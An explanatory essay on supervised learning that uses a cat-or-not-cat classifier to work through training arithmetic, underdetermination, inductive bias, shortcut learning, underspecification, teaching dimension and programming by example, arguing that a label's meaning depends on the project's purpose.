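# How labelled examples tell a machine-learning system what to do, and why a label's meaning depends on the project's purpose

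## Supervised learning and the cat or not-cat task

Supervised learning is a method of machine learning, in which people build programs from data instead of writing out the rules. Developers collect inputs such as photographs, emails or X-rays, label each one with the answer the finished system should give, and fit a mathematical function to the pairs. The function then gives answers for inputs that nobody has labelled. Quanta Magazine (2024) uses two common examples, finding cats in photos and spam in emails, to explain how supervised learning differs from unsupervised learning, where the examples have no labels and the algorithm sorts them into groups that no one specified in advance.

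The cat or not-cat task requires a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. Here the categories are "cat" and "not-cat".

Each picture is one input, and the computer receives it as numbers. In Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025), the picture is a grid of 50 by 50 grey pixels, or 2,500 numbers between 0 and 1. A teaching notebook, marimo's *Supervised learning*, uses colour photographs of cats and dogs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers each. A label is the answer attached to one input, and the person or model that assigns it is a labeller. The pictures and labels used in training make up the training set (10,000 photographs in the notebook). The model is a function that takes the pixel numbers and returns a single number between 0 and 1, which people read as the chance that the picture shows a cat. That output also depends on the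 model's parameters, which are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts.

In *Explaining supervised learning to a kid (or your boss)*, the statistician Cassie Kozyrkov (2018) puts her readers in the model's place. She shows them four labelled photographs and asks them to label a fifth. Readers can easily give the answer she expects, "Blorkle", because they have learned from the examples how to use a word that means nothing outside those photographs.

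Quanta Magazine illustrates the fitting with a map of two invented neighbouring regions, Square State and Triangle Territory. The border is not drawn, but some points are known to lie in one region or the other. A very simple model with two inputs, longitude and latitude, can represent any straight line across the map, and training shifts the line until most of the known points fall on the correct side. Pictures work the same way with more dimensions. Every 50-by-50 picture is a point in a space of 2,500 dimensions, the cat pictures occupy a complicated region of that space, and a large network of such simple models can represent a boundary complicated enough to enclose them. The labels constrain the boundary only at the labelled points, so many different boundaries can fit the same examples.

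### One training step

A very small model can illustrate the arithmetic. It has two inputs, which for one picture are 0.8 and 0.2, and three parameters: a weight for each input (0.5 and −1.0) and a bias (−0.6), which shifts the score by the same amount for every picture. Multiplying each input by its weight, then adding the two results and the bias, gives a score z of −0.4. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.40, so the model outputs a 40% chance of "cat" for this picture.

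The picture is labelled "cat". Training uses a number called the loss to measure how bad the model's output was. For this kind of task, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the chance the model gave to the labelled answer and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero only when p is 1. Here the model gave "cat" a chance of 0.4, so the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. It would be 0.11 if the chance were 0.9 and 4.6 if the chance were 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

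The next step is to adjust the parameters, which Ananthaswamy, in *The Conceptual Simplicity of Machine Learning*, describes as tweaking every one very slightly so that the loss on the same input falls a little. For this model, calculus gives the direction of each change. If the label is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "not-cat", subtracting the model's output from the label gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Each weight changes by this difference times its input times a step size, and the bias changes by the difference times the step size. The middle column below shows how the parameters change with a step size of 0.5, which is much larger than most projects would use but makes the change visible. The last column shows the result for the same picture and starting model if the labeller had written "not-cat".

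| | Before the step | After a step with the label "cat" | After a step with the label "not-cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Second weight | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.04 |
| Bias | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Chance of "cat" | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Loss | 0.92 for "cat", 0.51 for "not-cat" | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The loss fell in both cases, so the training worked both times. The procedure favours neither label. The pixels are identical, so the parameters moved in opposite directions only because the labeller chose a different label.

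Real training repeats this step a huge number of times, usually averaging over a batch of pictures each time, and the largest networks have billions or trillions of parameters. Calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error takes more arithmetic when the network has many layers, but the cycle stays the same. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026) describes the cycle as predicting, comparing the prediction with the correct answer, and adjusting by the difference.

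A low loss on the training set doesn't mean that the model is good, because it might have memorised the pictures. Wits University's *Supervised learning, by hand* demonstrates this by fitting curves to points. With enough adjustable coefficients, a curve can pass through every point, which brings the training error to zero. But as coefficients are added, the error on new points falls at first and then rises as the curve bends to follow the noise. Projects therefore keep back some labelled examples as a held-out test set (1,000 photographs in the marimo notebook) and use them only to measure the finished model. The aim is to measure generalisation, which is how a trained model answers inputs it was not trained on.

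The held-out pictures have to resemble the ones the system will be used on. Kozyrkov (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It When AI Makes Mistakes?*, describes a classifier for telling apart two cats, Tesla and Huxley. It passes its test by detecting the radiator behind Tesla in every photograph, including the test photographs.

A second limit, which better photographs would not remove, is that a test score measures agreement with the labels on the test pictures. Those labels commonly come from the same labellers, with the same habits, as the training labels. The labels that a project treats as correct, in training or in testing, are its ground truth. If the labellers labelled every tiger "cat", a model that does the same will get full marks on the tigers, whether or not anyone wanted a system that treats tigers as cats.

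### Why people give examples instead of rules

Learning from labelled examples is an indirect way to get a program, and many jobs don't need it. Payroll software doesn't learn to calculate tax from examples, because the tax code already states the rules and a programmer can write them into the software.

A small child can recognise a cat in a photograph at a glance, but it is hard to write rules that let a program do the same. A programmer might start by requiring two pointed ears, whiskers, fur and a tail. These rules would reject the Scottish Fold, whose ears lie flat, the nearly hairless Sphynx and tailless Manx cats, but they would accept a fox. The programmer can add exceptions, but a worse difficulty is that the program receives only 2,500 grey values, with nothing to mark which of them belong to an ear. Before the program could apply the rule about ears, someone would have to define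 "ear" in terms of pixels for every angle, distance and kind of light.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called knowledge like the child's tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", a line that *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces to the book's opening pages. His example, in the passage reproduced by Knowledge Jump, was that we can recognise a person's face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it. In 2014 the economist David Autor used the idea to explain which jobs had resisted automation. As Encyclopedia.pub recounts, he gave the name Polanyi's paradox to the fact that people perform many tasks by intuition without being able to state the procedure they follow.

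Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, though no one has written out the skill of driving as explicit instructions. Programs whose parameters come from training on examples can do much of the driving. Some philosophers had assumed that programming means writing procedures down, and concluded that tacit knowledge would be a permanent barrier. Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody can spell out for a computer, a claim that *Rise of the Machine* revisits (Lowney, 2026). Dreyfus may well have been right about the skill, but computers turned out not to need it in written form.

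Kozyrkov (2019), in *The simplest explanation of machine learning you’ll ever read*, describes supervised learning as explaining "with examples, not instructions". People who can't say how they recognise a cat can still easily point out a thousand cats and a thousand other things, and the learning algorithm uses these examples to produce the instructions they could not write. The argument is strong for clear cases, but it assumes that the person choosing the labels already knows the answer and lacks only the words to explain it.

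### The dataset as source code

"Software 2.0", a 2017 essay by Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, is the best-known account of how this changes programming. Boykis (2017) quoted its central contrast in *Data ex machina*. Software 1.0 consists of explicit instructions that a programmer writes, whereas Software 2.0 consists of the weights of a neural network, which no one writes by hand because there are millions of them. The programmer instead specifies what the program should do, for instance with a dataset of input and output pairs, and a computer searches the space of possible programs for one that does it.

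Karpathy then made the comparison exact, in a passage that Willison (2022) reproduces. In ordinary software, a tool called a compiler turns human-written source code into a binary, the file that the machine runs. In Software 2.0 the source code has two parts. One is the dataset, which defines the desirable behaviour, and the other is the architecture of the network, which supplies a rough skeleton with the details still to be filled in. Training plays the part of the compiler, and the finished network is the binary. Since architectures and training systems were becoming standard goods, Karpathy expected most of the active development to consist of growing and cleaning labelled datasets. Lecture notes from Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019) reduce the new job description to a few words: "2.0 programmers label data". (Karpathy has since added a Software 3.0, in which,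 by the summary in Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, people program a large language model in English and the prompt is the source code.)

Suppose a cat detector accepts lions and its owners don't want it to. If the detector is hand-written, a programmer finds the line of code responsible and changes it, or adds a line that excludes animals with manes. A trained network has no such line, so its owners find the lions in the dataset, change their labels to "not-cat", add more lions if there were only a few, and train the network again. Labelling a picture is in that sense a way of programming the network, and a labeller who decides that lions are cats has made a design decision, perhaps without knowing it.

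The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a dataset does not determine how the program should classify pictures outside it. Source code in a well-defined language does settle what the program should do, so two correct compilers will produce binaries that behave alike. Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same photographs can produce networks that agree on every training picture but disagree on a new one. Karpathy partly concedes this by including the architecture in the source code, since the dataset alone would not be enough to produce a program.

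### Whether a tiger counts as a cat

In 2018 Kozyrkov told beginners that the label "is the right answer". Two years later she reconsidered this in a longer essay on the website Towards Data Science, "What is Ground Truth in AI? (A warning.)". There she returned to the cat or not-cat task and asked whether a tiger counts as a cat.

The data-labelling company Aya Data describes the same exercise on its page about ground truth. The task is to label each of six pictures "cat" or "not-cat". Several are easy, but people hesitate over the sixth, a tiger. Tigers belong to the cat family, so "cat" is acceptable for a system meant to tell cats from other animals. But if the system is meant to warn people which animals are dangerous to keep as pets, it is wrong to give the tiger the same label as a house cat. Aya Data quotes Kozyrkov's conclusion that the right answers in machine learning are "usually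 in the eye of the beholder", so a system designed for one purpose may not work for another.

The labeller hesitates over the sixth picture because the people running the project have not decided whether "cat" includes tigers, or have decided and not passed it on. Polanyi's point does not explain this hesitation, since anyone can see at once that the animal is a tiger. Writing "Big cats count as not-cat" takes a few seconds, whereas conveying the same ruling by examples requires consistently labelled tigers in the training set, and probably lions and leopards as well. The usual case for examples is that people can recognise an ordinary tabby without being able to state the rule they are using, but here they could state the rule in one line as soon as somebody chose it.

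Every dataset depends on choices like this one, even if its makers didn't notice them. In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) cite Kozyrkov's essay when they argue that a human team decides how to define the problem and what would count as an ideal solution, well before any model is trained. The target concept is the category the team wants its system to recognise, as the team would apply it to every case. For the cat classifier, it would have to include a decision on tigers, lions, cartoon cats, and a cat's tail disappearing behind a sofa. A labelled dataset is a finite sample of that concept, and the team may have no settled view on some of those cases.

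## How examples specify a task and what they leave open

Suppose the team has decided how to label every case, including the tail behind the sofa, and its labellers make no mistakes. The labels still cover only the pictures in the dataset, and people will run the classifier on other pictures. Many different rules can fit the same examples equally well but give different answers elsewhere. This is called underdetermination. Photographs allow too many rules to list, so it helps to start with a task that has few enough to count.

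### Five labels and eight rules

Three yes/no features can describe a picture of a feline: whether the animal is a pet, whether it is small, and whether the picture is real (a photograph, not a drawing). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of picture. A rule assigns "cat" or "not-cat" to each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, most of which make little sense. A labeller labels five of the eight kinds.

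| Picture | Pet | Small | Real | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a pet house cat | yes | yes | yes | cat |
| Photo of a wild tiger | no | no | yes | not-cat |
| Photo of a pet tiger | yes | no | yes | not-cat |
| Drawing of a wild lion | no | no | no | not-cat |
| Drawing of a small wildcat | no | yes | no | not-cat |
| Drawing of a pet house cat | yes | yes | no | (none) |
| Photo of a small wildcat | no | yes | yes | (none) |
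| Drawing of a pet tiger | yes | no | no | (none) |

Each label rules out half of the remaining rules, so the count falls from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. These eight rules cover every way of labelling the other three kinds of picture. Four classify the drawn house cat as a cat and four don't, and they split evenly on the photographed wildcat and the drawn pet tiger too. So if all 256 rules are allowed, the five labels carry no information about the other three kinds of picture. Even after two more labels, two rules would remain, and they would label the last kind of picture differently.

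If we allow only rules of the form "all of these features must be present", there are also eight of them, counting the one with an empty list of features, which accepts everything. The photo of the wild tiger eliminates the empty rule and "real". The photo of the pet tiger eliminates "pet" and "pet and real", and the drawing of the wildcat eliminates "small", leaving three rules.

| Unlabelled picture | "Pet and small" | "Small and real" | "Pet, small and real" |
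|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a pet tiger | not-cat | not-cat | not-cat |
| Drawing of a pet house cat | cat | not-cat | not-cat |
| Photo of a small wildcat | not-cat | cat | not-cat |

Nobody labelled a drawn pet tiger, but every surviving rule now rejects it because each requires the animal to be small. Reaching an answer for an unlabelled case like this is generalisation, and the restriction made it possible. Without the restriction, the same labels left four rules accepting the drawn pet tiger and four rejecting it.

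The restriction could also be a mistake. "Small, and either a pet or photographed" fits all five labels, and someone could reasonably want that rule, but it isn't on the list, so this learner can't reach it however many more labels it gets. The labels and the restriction also leave open how to classify the drawn house cat and the photographed wildcat. To settle those cases, somebody has to say what the classifier is for.

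The gap is much wider for real pictures. Even if each pixel in a 50-by-50 picture could only be black or white, there would be about 10^752 possible pictures, and a training set of 10,000 labelled pictures would include almost none of them.

### Inductive bias and no free lunch

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples. Gordon and Desjardins quote Tom Mitchell's classic 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. The list of permitted rules above is a strict bias because it forbids some rules outright. A bias can also be a preference, as when a learner allows all 256 rules but tries the shorter ones first.

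In a neural network nobody writes the bias down as a list. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to four sources: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small pattern detectors all over the picture, which makes it harder for the network to use an object's location. The usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor that works. (Counting the training data as a source stretches Mitchell's definition, but the four do interact, and engineers adjust all of them.)

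The best-known argument that no single bias suits every task is the no-free-lunch result. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain it with an example the same size as the feline one. Their bowls of oatmeal have three yes/no features, which gives eight kinds of bowl and 256 possible rules for which bowls are tasty. The same counting applies to the feline pictures. Whatever a learner answers for the three unlabelled kinds of picture, exactly one of the eight remaining rules matches all three answers, three rules match two of them, three match one, and one matches none. Averaged over the eight rules, every learner gets half the new cases right, the same as expected from tossing a coin.

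Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which the first has the lower expected error as there are targets on which the second does. The theorem counts errors only on inputs outside the training set and holds for simple right-or-wrong scoring. By the same count, cross-validation, the standard practice of comparing algorithms on data held back from training and keeping the best, does no better than keeping the worst.

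The result depends on averaging over all possible targets with equal weight, an assumption that critics have challenged. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that learning is by definition impossible in a world where every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, so it is no surprise that all learners perform equally well there. Wolpert (2020) replies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he uses the equal weighting to show that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another has assumed something about which targets are likely, and that he never advocated it as a description of the world. We can't tell which algorithm suits the real world merely from the fact that its targets aren't all equally likely.

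Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this concedes too much to Wolpert, who they say must justify putting any probabilities on targets at all. They accept a weaker statement that needs no averaging: for every learner that produces a rule from data alone, there is some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. But many standard methods also take a second input, the set of rules to consider, and theorists can prove that such a method does about as well as that set permits. I think this version is more useful for labelling projects because it makes the assumption explicit, so people can examine it. The learner restricted to "all of these features" works properly given its set of rules, but that set may not suit the task.

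*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a more ambitious reply, arguing for a universal bias that would succeed in all interesting domains. Its argument uses algorithmic information theory, which measures something's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Even if the argument is right, it helps little with the two open pictures, because "pet and small" and "small and real" are equally short.

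### Grue, quus and the classifier

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same gap in the 1950s, using an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date, say the end of 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds first examined in 2031. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction therefore requires a distinction between predicates that can be projected onto new cases and predicates that can't.

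"Grue" looks contrived because its definition contains a date, but Goodman argued that the need for a date depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Someone brought up on "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". In the feline example, the choice of features is likewise part of the bias. If the team had also recorded the feature "pet or photographed", the rule that the restricted learner could never reach would become "small, and pet-or-photographed", an ordinary member of the list.

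Goodman's own solution was to prefer the more entrenched word. People have projected "green" to new cases many times and "grue" never, so he chose "green". *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) says this solution has had surprisingly little attention, and connects it with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

Kripke's puzzle is about what makes it true that someone means one thing by a word and not another. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Define "quus" as a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All of the person's past answers fit both addition and quus, so those answers can't establish that by "plus" they meant addition, and that 68 plus 57 ought to be 125 and not 5. Any instruction they once gave themselves, such as "count out both heaps together",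 has the same problem, because it consists of words that they have also applied only finitely often.

The analogy with machine learning is exact up to a point. A finite set of labels is compatible with many ways of labelling new cases, so something besides the labels has to select one. The habits of a linguistic community do this in Goodman's case, and the architecture and training procedure do it in a neural network.

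But an engineer's problem is easier than Goodman's in one respect, because a team worried about drawn cats can collect some now, while nobody can yet examine an emerald in 2031. The engineer also doesn't need to justify induction, and needs only a bias that works tolerably well on the pictures the system will be given.

For a classifier, Kripke's puzzle applies to what the team meant by its labels. The function that a trained network computes is no mystery for practical purposes, because the network has an output for every possible picture and anyone can run it to see that output. But the output may still be wrong. Kripke likewise distinguished how a person would answer from how they should answer, given what they meant. How a classifier should answer depends on what the team meant. If the team labelled 10,000 photographs "cat", there may be no fact about whether it meant the word to cover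 drawings until somebody decides. Unlike Kripke's sceptic, the team can make that decision, write it down and continue its work.

### Networks that learned a different rule

This ambiguity matters in practice because trained networks often learn a different rule from the one people had in mind. In a 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues described a small demonstration in which they trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these examples: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the stars and moons around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to go by location.

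Nothing had gone wrong with the training. As "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" points out, the network could not have inferred from those pictures that people wanted it to go by shape. The paper adds that which rule is the intended one is in the eye of the beholder, the phrase Kozyrkov used about tigers. It calls a rule like "go by location" a shortcut, meaning a rule that performs well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. The paper also collects cases from real systems. Classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed cows on beaches. A pneumonia detector had learned to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and got reasonable results by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

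If networks have these defects only because they reproduce a skew in their training pictures, then networks trained identically on the same pictures should all have the same defects. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other chance details of training.

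The 50 networks scored almost the same on the ordinary test set, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7%. That drop alone shows only that the test was hard, but the scores also spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A network's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated one. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two networks from the batch disagreed about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

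"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data and has no way of telling them apart. The feline example shows the same problem on a small scale. In full-scale training, the random seed determines which of these models is returned. Even a simple model can be underspecified, as the paper shows with the standard equations for an epidemic. In these equations, early case counts reveal only the growth rate, which is the infection rate minus the recovery rate. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits an infection rate of 0.3 with a recovery rate of 0.1 (an illness lasting ten days), but also an infection rate of 0.7 with a recovery rate of 0.5 (an illness lasting two days). The two curves are the same early on, but the first peaks with about 30%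 of the population ill and the second with about 4.5%.

The paper's medical example worries me most. The team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, again varying only the random start of the final training stage. Their performance varied noticeably more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, so a clinic with that camera would get a better or worse model depending on the random start.

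These experiments are six years old and used networks that are small by present standards, but work from the past year or so suggests that the effect persists. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines medical imaging, where papers often claim that a new method beats an old one by about 1%. It finds that, assuming a modest amount of underspecification, such a claim is very likely to be false, and a larger test set doesn't help. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to minimising average error, since a model can lower that error by exploiting any feature that happens to correlate with the label. It argues that neither scaling nor naive fine-tuning easily fixes this.

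*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a simple task in which the true signal depends on two inputs jointly, so neither is useful alone, while a separate, simpler feature merely tends to accompany the right answer. It proves that under standard training the simpler feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. This is a problem for repair methods that assume the network has also learned the true signal and only has to be adjusted to use it.

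Finding shortcuts after training is possible but unreliable. For *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five misleading correlations in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The paper's detection method described three of the four clearly, but described the fourth, which was based on the sound of wind, only as "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms, but the researchers already knew which correlations to expect, unlike a team working with ordinary data.

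Researchers can also easily see shortcuts where there are none. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that identifying the hospital from a model's internal features doesn't show that the model relies on that information for diagnosis. The review cites an experiment on a model for tissue images in which a correction cut the accuracy of hospital identification from 0.948 to 0.579, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Disease detection fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the hospital information was unnecessary for detecting disease.

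D'Amour and colleagues detected underspecification by retraining and looking for disagreement, but agreement between retrained models doesn't show that the task was clear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed information from programming tasks so that each description allowed several readings, then asked language models for ten solutions to each. On one benchmark of short Python problems, all ten programs behaved identically for between 50% and 73% of the vague tasks, depending on the model and the test. In those cases the model had followed the same reading every time, often the wrong one, and comparing its programs would not have revealed that another reading existed. Removing information did much less damage when the prompt also contained a few worked inputs and outputs, though it still did some. If every learner has the same bias, they will agree about the drawn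 house cat, and their agreement is no evidence about what the team wanted.

### Choosing examples that rule more out

The most useful new examples are those on which the rules that fit the existing examples disagree. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a million more photographs like them won't help the system distinguish "cow" from "grass", but one photograph of a cow on a beach would help.

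In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) defined a measure of how many examples it takes to specify a rule. In their setup, a helpful teacher knows the target rule and picks the examples, assuming only that the learner will choose some rule consistent with them. The teaching dimension of a set of rules is the smallest number of examples the teacher needs to single out the hardest rule to teach in that set.

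Suppose a rule has the form "all of these features must be present". If there are n features and the rule requires r of them, the teacher needs exactly r + 1 examples, or n if that is smaller. The teacher first shows a positive example that has only the required features. Then, for each required feature, the teacher shows a negative example that differs from the positive one only in lacking that feature.

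To teach "pet and small" among the felines takes three examples:

- a drawing of a pet house cat, labelled "cat", which shows that a picture needn't be real;
- a drawing of a small wildcat, labelled "not-cat", which shows that the animal must be a pet;
- a drawing of a pet tiger, labelled "not-cat", which shows that it must be small.

The labeller's five examples in the earlier table fit three different rules. These three examples fit only one, because each negative differs from the positive in a single feature. The photo of the wild tiger differed from the photo of the house cat in two features, so a learner couldn't tell which of them was why the tiger wasn't given the label.

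The teacher can use fewer examples only because the set of possible rules is restricted. If all 256 rules are possible, the teacher has to label all eight kinds of picture. Goldman and Kearns also show that even a small set of rules can take many examples to teach. One such set contains "everything is a cat" and every rule of the form "everything except this one picture is a cat". To teach the rule without exceptions, the teacher must label every picture, because any unlabelled picture could be the exception.

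Often no available teacher knows both the target and the learner's list of rules. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs it wants labelled, usually those on which its remaining candidates disagree. With the three surviving feline rules, a label for the drawn pet tiger would not narrow the list, since all three already classify it as "not-cat". A label for the drawn house cat would rule out at least one. If the label is "cat", only "pet and small" is left. If it is "not-cat", two rules are left, and a label for the photographed wildcat decides between them.

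*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of choosing examples for a task with a single cut-off, such as the weight below which a feline counts as small. With n randomly chosen examples, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/n. With n well-chosen questions, it shrinks as 1/2^n, because each question can halve the interval where the cut-off might lie. An error of 1% therefore takes on the order of a hundred random examples or about seven questions. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just on each side of it. A team that hasn't decided on the cut-off can't produce those two examples.

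A single example can also greatly change how a trained network generalizes, at least in artificial settings. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) describes networks trained on facts about small invented worlds, where the facts left one underlying law ambiguous. The researchers then added one fact that resolved the ambiguity and continued training. At the three depths they tested, the networks correctly answered 77%, 100% and 100% of the combinations they had never seen. Copies trained further from the same starting point without the extra fact answered 11%, 3% and 3% correctly, almost the same as before the additional training.

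It is harder to know which fact is missing when the examples are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues report that changing the training data to block a particular shortcut works, for instance when image classifiers tend to go by surface texture and ignore shape. But someone has to suspect the shortcut first. One way to find possible shortcuts is to compare two models that score equally well and look for an input on which they give different answers. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest test that would separate two candidate models.

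### Ranking the programs that fit

Underdetermination is especially severe in programming by example, because users will supply only one or two examples. The best-known product is Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. A user types the desired result next to one or two rows of a spreadsheet, and the software finds a short program that produces those results and runs it on the remaining rows.

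Suppose a cell contains "Missing page numbers, 1993" and the user types "1993" beside it. The user might want the first number in the cell, the last number, the first number after a comma, or the text "1993" in every row. If the next cell reads "64-67, 1995", the first rule returns 64, the second and third return 1995, and the fourth returns 1993. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* reports that around 10^100 distinct programs can fit the examples in realistic cases, and that Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single example.

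The software therefore ranks the programs that fit the examples and runs the top one. The ranking is an inductive bias that engineers can read, adjust and measure. In *Programming by Examples*, Gulwani and Jain compared three ways of choosing a program on 300 tasks taken from customers: picking at random, picking the shortest, and using a ranking learned from other tasks. The figures, rounded to whole percentages, are the share of tasks for which the top-ranked program was correct.

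| Way of ranking | One example | Two examples | Three examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ranking | 69% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Shortest program | 2% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Random choice | 14% | 54% | 77% | 87% |

How the programs are ranked matters a great deal with one example but hardly at all with four, since few wrong programs fit all four. With one example, preferring short programs does worse than chance, likely because a very short program can fit the example by printing a constant, like "1993" in every row. A second example rules out those programs, and simplicity becomes a decent guide. This doesn't refute the case for a universal simplicity bias, which measures simplicity differently, but it does show that a reasonable bias can do very badly when there are few examples.

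Both learned and hand-tuned rankings can favour the wrong program. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* describes a user who wants to put a title in front of names and types "Dr. Rebecca" next to "Rebecca". The existing system turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". Its ranking penalised programs with a lot of fixed text and favoured programs that copy the start of the input, so the system chose a program that built the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of "Rebecca". A ranking learned from the structure of other programs made the same mistake. The researchers fixed it by looking at what the program did as it ran. It had copied overlapping pieces of the same cell, which the programs people want seldom do.

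When ranking isn't enough, the software can prompt the user for another example. Gulwani and Jain describe doing this with distinguishing inputs. The system finds several programs that fit, searches the user's remaining rows for one on which they give different results, and prompts the user for what that row should contain. In the feline example, this method would select the drawn house cat. A spreadsheet user nearly always knows the answer because they know what they want the column for, but a labeller looking at a drawn house cat may never have heard what the classifier is for.

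## Why the boundary of a category depends on its use

Looking harder at the drawn house cat won't tell the labeller which answer is right, because the missing information isn't in the picture. A short argument explains why:

1. People use labels to make decisions, such as whether to open a door.
2. People making different decisions need to group different cases together.
3. So some inputs have a correct label only once somebody has chosen the decision.

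The meaning of labels like these depends on the project's purpose. Kozyrkov's tiger is one example, but a single example doesn't show how widely the argument applies, and each step of the argument could be disputed.

People don't always have a decision in mind when they label things. Someone may label the birds in a garden out of curiosity, and many datasets are still used after the job they were made for has ended. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in their position paper *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, mention the Adult dataset, whose makers collected it to demonstrate a data visualisation tool. Researchers have since used it for many other purposes. Still, whoever uses the labels later will use them to decide or predict something. Labellers who don't know the use fall back on the ordinary meaning of the word. The ordinary meaning of "cat" is enough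 to label a tabby on a rug but gives little guidance on a cartoon cat.

Only some pairs of decisions require different groupings. A search for photos of one's pets and a count of the strays in a street have different purposes, but they could share nearly all their labels.

The conclusion also assumes that a correct label is one that leads to the right decision. Someone who thinks a correct label is one that matches the meaning of the word "cat" can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. And because the conclusion covers only some inputs, it doesn't support the idea that labels are arbitrary.

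### Seven pictures and four projects

Four imaginary projects give a sense of how often the answer changes. Each uses the labels "cat" and "not-cat".

- A pet-photo search finds pictures of the family cat among the thousands on a phone.
- A cat flap has a camera facing the garden and unlocks when the answer is "cat".
- A zoo escape alarm has cameras on the visitors' paths and calls the keepers when the answer is "cat".
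- A sorter of book illustrations files scanned pictures under subject headings for a library.

| Picture | Pet-photo search | Cat flap | Zoo escape alarm | Illustration sorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House cat | cat | cat | not-cat | cat |
| Lion | not-cat | never arises | cat | not-cat |
| Cartoon cat | not-cat | never arises | not-cat | cat |
| Cat statue | not-cat | not-cat | not-cat | cat |
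| Tin of cat food | not-cat | not-cat | not-cat | not-cat |
| Cat half hidden behind a sofa | cat | never arises | never arises | cat |
| Cat beside a dog | cat | not-cat | not-cat | cat |

Five of the seven pictures count as cats for some uses but not for others. The zoo's alarm should go off for the lion but not the house cat, because it exists for big cats and the keepers would soon ignore it if it went off for every stray. The cartoon and the statue count for the library because its readers want pictures of cats in any form. They don't count for the phone's owner, who is looking for the family pet, and the statue doesn't count for the flap because a stone cat in the garden would hold it open all day. The phone's owner would be annoyed if the search left out the picture of a cat beside a dog, but the flap has to stay shut for that pair because the dog could follow the cat in.

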